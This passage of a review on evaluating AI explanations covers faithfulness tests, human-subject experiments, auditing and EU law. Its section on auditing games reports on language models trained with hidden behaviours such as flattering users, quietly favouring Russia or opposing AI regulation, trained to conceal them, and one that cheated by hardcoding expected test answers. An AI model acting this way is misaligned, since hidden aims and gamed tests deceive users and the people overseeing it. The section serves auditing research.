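Philosophers have long faced a similar problem in defining what it means for a physical system to implement a program. If the definition is loose enough, a rock implements any program, because someone can always match the rock's successive states to the program's steps. Many expected causal requirements to rule this out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger version of this argument, because the theorem applies to a definition that already includes such requirements.

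Restricting the map may not be enough to prevent false matches. Sutter and colleagues say their problem does not arise with linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps made this more likely. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation does not prove the real variable is absent, because the network may represent it non-linearly. *Parasite Features* therefore recommends harder tasks, which give a false match more chances to fail, and more flexible maps when simple ones don't work.

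*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also allows more than one map between an algorithm and a network. It defines a representation using linear maps that can't amplify activity, so a map can't turn a barely detectable signal into a large one. Any such restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and if the assumption is wrong for a particular network, the test may reject a correct explanation.

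### Twelve properties of a good explanation

Nauta and colleagues argue that researchers should measure more than faithfulness. They divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including faithfulness, which they call "correctness".

| Concerns | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Does the explanation match what the model does? |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
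| Content | Consistency | Does the method give the same explanation for identical inputs and for models that behave identically? |
| Content | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Content | Contrastivity | Does the explanation distinguish this output from others? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How complicated are the features it refers to? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How short is it? |
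| Presentation | Composition | How clear are its format and organisation? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does it include accurate information about uncertainty? |
| User | Context | Does it suit the user and their needs? |
| User | Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know or believe? |
| User | Controllability | Can the user question or adjust it? |

An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. Rudin's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" may each be correct, but they lack contrastivity because they look the same.

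Some of the properties also conflict. A full list of a network's weights is complete but not compact. The map of the hospital's watermark is correct but incoherent to a radiologist, who knows that watermarks don't cause pneumonia. If a bank refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, two applicants whose incomes differ by £1 may need quite different explanations, so a method that enforces continuity would hide the cut-off. Consistency can also conflict with correctness. If two networks always give the same answers, an explanation of their behaviour should be the same for both, but an explanation of their internal steps should differ if the steps do.

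Nauta and colleagues want researchers to report the properties separately instead of declaring a model interpretable or not. A developer looking for faults may then choose a long, correct explanation that few customers could follow, while a bank can see what it loses by shortening an explanation. Nauta and colleagues also see promise in training models to score well on such measures. But training would exploit any fault in a measure, just as blurring improved ROAR scores without adding information about the network.

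## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who receives it

A faithful explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people do something better. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but often worse at correcting its mistakes. Another large experiment found that explanations could make people accept an AI's advice even when the advice was wrong.

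### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

- **Application-grounded:** Experts do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people.
- **Human-grounded:** Lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. This costs less and allows a larger sample.
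- **Functionally grounded:** Nobody takes part. A measurable property, such as the number of rules in a list, stands in for quality.

The deletion and randomisation tests described earlier are functionally grounded, because nobody has to use the explanations. Such tests are cheap to run, but they rely on earlier evidence that the property they measure matters to people. For example, cutting a decision tree from ten questions to five improves it only if people do better with the shorter tree.

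Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table to connect the levels. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. Patterns in the table might then predict which method suits a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect time and expertise to matter, since a nurse has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. The table would be expensive to fill because every cell requires an experiment with real users.

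### How a simulatability experiment works

In a forward simulation test, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, they also see the output and say what would change it. With the bank's rule list, they might predict whether the model will approve an applicant, or say what a refused applicant would have to change to be approved. The correct answer is what the model would do, even if the model is wrong about the applicant.

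Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used forward simulation to test whether simple, visible models help people. Their model predicted the prices of apartments in New York. The experiment had three steps:

1. Participants practised on ten apartments. For each one they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the actual price.
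2. They saw a new apartment and guessed what the model would predict.
3. They saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it and p the participant's estimate of the price, the two main measures are:

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|

Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million. It predicts $1.2 million, and she then estimates the price at $1.1 million. Her simulation error is $200,000 and her deviation is $100,000. For ordinary apartments, a small deviation is good, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants.

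### Visible models and missed mistakes

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with eight. Half of the people shown each model saw the weight on every feature, and the other half saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. The two models made the same rounded predictions on almost every apartment, so differences between the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

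As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch an error. Each had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see that weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box did (p = 0.003), although seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. Their estimates were also less accurate for the two-bathroom apartment, a real one with a known price.

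A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew that there was a model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $0.8 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.0 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. People with visible models corrected mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layouts.

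The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. The note essentially eliminated the disadvantage of the visible models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. If so, a bank could reduce the problem by flagging unusual applications alongside the explanation, though it would need a way to recognise them.

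The participants were lay people, and in the first three experiments they received a flat payment regardless of accuracy. An estate agent might have immediately noticed that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was odd. The results are still evidence against the assumption that anyone who can predict a model's output can also tell when it is wrong.

### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

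Many studies have reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation could raise the 75% just by persuading people to follow the AI's advice more often, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

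Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, to see whether explanations would help the two do better together than either did alone. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. One group saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, either words highlighted by LIME or passages and arguments that a researcher had prepared.

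On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence score, and the researcher's own explanations did no better than LIME's.

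These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would roughly cancel out a loss of five points on the other eight. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

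Participants' opinions of the AI's help did not reliably indicate whether explanations improved their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% found the help useful when it came with one kind of researcher-written explanation, compared with 57% when it came only with a confidence score, but the explanations did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

### The average across 106 experiments

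Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

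Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less emphasis on studying them. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, because experiments with explanations differed from those without them in many other ways, and an average over all kinds of explanation could hide a few that work.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

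| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This could be why explanations often fail to help. Someone can recognise a bad reason for calling a hotel review fake only if they know what fake reviews look like, and then they may not need the explanation.

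*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds that explanations were associated with better joint results when participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not. Feedback may let people learn which explanations to trust. But this finding comes from comparing different studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and adding explanations to a confidence score still did not improve results.

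*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this kind of comparison using AI agents that find new experiments, read the papers and extract the results with little human involvement. It estimates the gap between people working with AI and the better of the two alone at −0.35. The margins of error overlap with those of the earlier estimate, so the larger gap is not good evidence that people and AI have become worse at working together.

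### How data scientists use explanation tools

Engineers are a more promising audience, because they understand models and can test what an explanation suggests. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools. Each received a dataset about people's incomes and a model trained on it. Six had the graphs of a generalized additive model, and five had SHAP. The researchers had altered the data to include problems that engineers often meet, then asked questions that should have led participants to find them.

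| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| It is hard to find improvements from only 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |
| The average age, 38, replaces some people's real ages | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours fall into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
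| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

The problem with age should have been visible in either tool. The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Seven of the 11 participants did not identify the cause. Participants could spot the problem with the old data without a graph, by thinking about inflation and social change.

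Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed, even after a standard tutorial. Many trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available, and leaned towards deploying a model even when something about it looked suspicious. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense, though less often among experienced participants. The researchers did not observe anyone looking for the same problems without a tool, so they documented misuse but couldn't show whether the tools helped overall.

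In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) also studied the role of experience, observing and interviewing 23 data scientists. Novices used the tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. The two groups may therefore need different guidance for the same tool.

### Searching for planted behaviours in language models

Researchers test tools for language models in a similar way, with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in a 2025 game run by Marks and other researchers found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its training rewards. People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent.

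They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each version was also trained not to reveal its behaviour. The agent questioned each version, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a lenient standard.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool didn't look inside the model at all. It used a helper model to write many different openings for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity gave more modest results, and these depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

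- On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, with the weaker training against confessing, the internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
- On models that had learned from example conversations, again with the weaker training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points.

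Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with particular behaviours. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found this opposition in one of 16 runs without the autoencoders and in eight with them. Two tools that use only the model's text raised the number to 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to use good evidence, much as the data scientists did. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. A strong clue was that one of its active features was for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about coding and never tested for the cheating.

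### Predicting behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training can leave traces in a model's activity that are unrelated to the current prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring behaviours instead. For example, the open model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not produce. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

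The researchers put thousands of prompts through several models, and an AI agent picked out odd responses and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Each test showed whether a given edit changed the behaviour. A second agent then had to predict these results, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of three tools that read the model's activity. The tools were a sparse autoencoder and two networks trained to describe the activity in words.

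None of the tools improved the predictions, whichever of three model families made them. The agent changed its answers in response to the tools, but the helpful changes were offset by others that misled it. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. For one tool, an explicit causal statement appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

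Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent intervene on the prompt or the model's activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The study therefore did not evaluate steering or swapping internal states, which provide much of the best evidence in mechanistic interpretability. It also used AI agents as the readers, and people might use the same outputs differently.

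The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text. Reading these explanations improved weak models' predictions but worsened strong models' predictions, because the explanations were often confident, specific and wrong. Averaging the results across readers would have hidden this difference.

### Checking automatic metrics against a task

User studies are expensive and rare, so researchers will keep using automatic metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a way to make these more informative, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. It treats the usefulness of a metric as a hypothesis to test on people doing a particular task. For a bank whose engineers look for faults in its loan model, researchers might proceed as follows:

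1. Define success, for example as the share of planted faults that engineers find in an hour.
2. Give groups of engineers explanations from several different methods and measure their success.
3. Calculate an automatic metric, such as stability, for the same explanations.
4. Check whether engineers did better with the methods that scored better.
5. If they did, use the metric to screen new methods for this task.

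The apartment experiments show why the task has to be specific. A small number of visible features was a good sign that people could predict the model's output, but not that they could correct its errors. Someone who validated "few features" on prediction and then relied on it for error correction would have chosen the wrong design.

Moshkovitz and colleagues present the approach as a cheaper complement to studies with people, because each new task still needs at least one such study. A match could also occur by chance when only four or five methods are compared. Developers may learn to exploit the metric, so researchers would have to repeat the study with people from time to time.

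### What the law requires

Only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey said they used explanations to comply with regulations. But as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the company responsible for such an assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise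 and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can demand that the system's user clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so it is uncertain how much people can use Article 86 before then.

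The kinds of explanation described earlier meet the Court's standard to different degrees.

| Explanation | What it gives a refused applicant | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | The procedure the bank applied and the facts that decided the case | The bank has to use such a model in the first place |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change in her data that would have reversed the decision | It may leave out other data that counted against her |
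| Feature attribution | A score for each piece of her data | The scores depend on a baseline, and she may misread them |
| Circuit or attribution graph | Part of the network's internal procedure | It is too technical for most people |
| A language model's written reasoning | Reasons in ordinary language | They may differ from the procedure the model applied |

Counterfactual explanations come closest to the Court's suggestion. But the Court also wants the applicant to understand which data the bank used, so the bank would probably have to add a list of the main factors.

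The Court's standard requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the company actually did, and intelligible to an ordinary person. The applicant also needs it for a more specific purpose than general understanding, which is to contest the decision. A suitable experiment would give refused applicants different explanations of decisions that contain planted errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, and count how many find the error and challenge it. The studies above measured how well people predict models, judge reviews or estimate prices, and none of them tested this.
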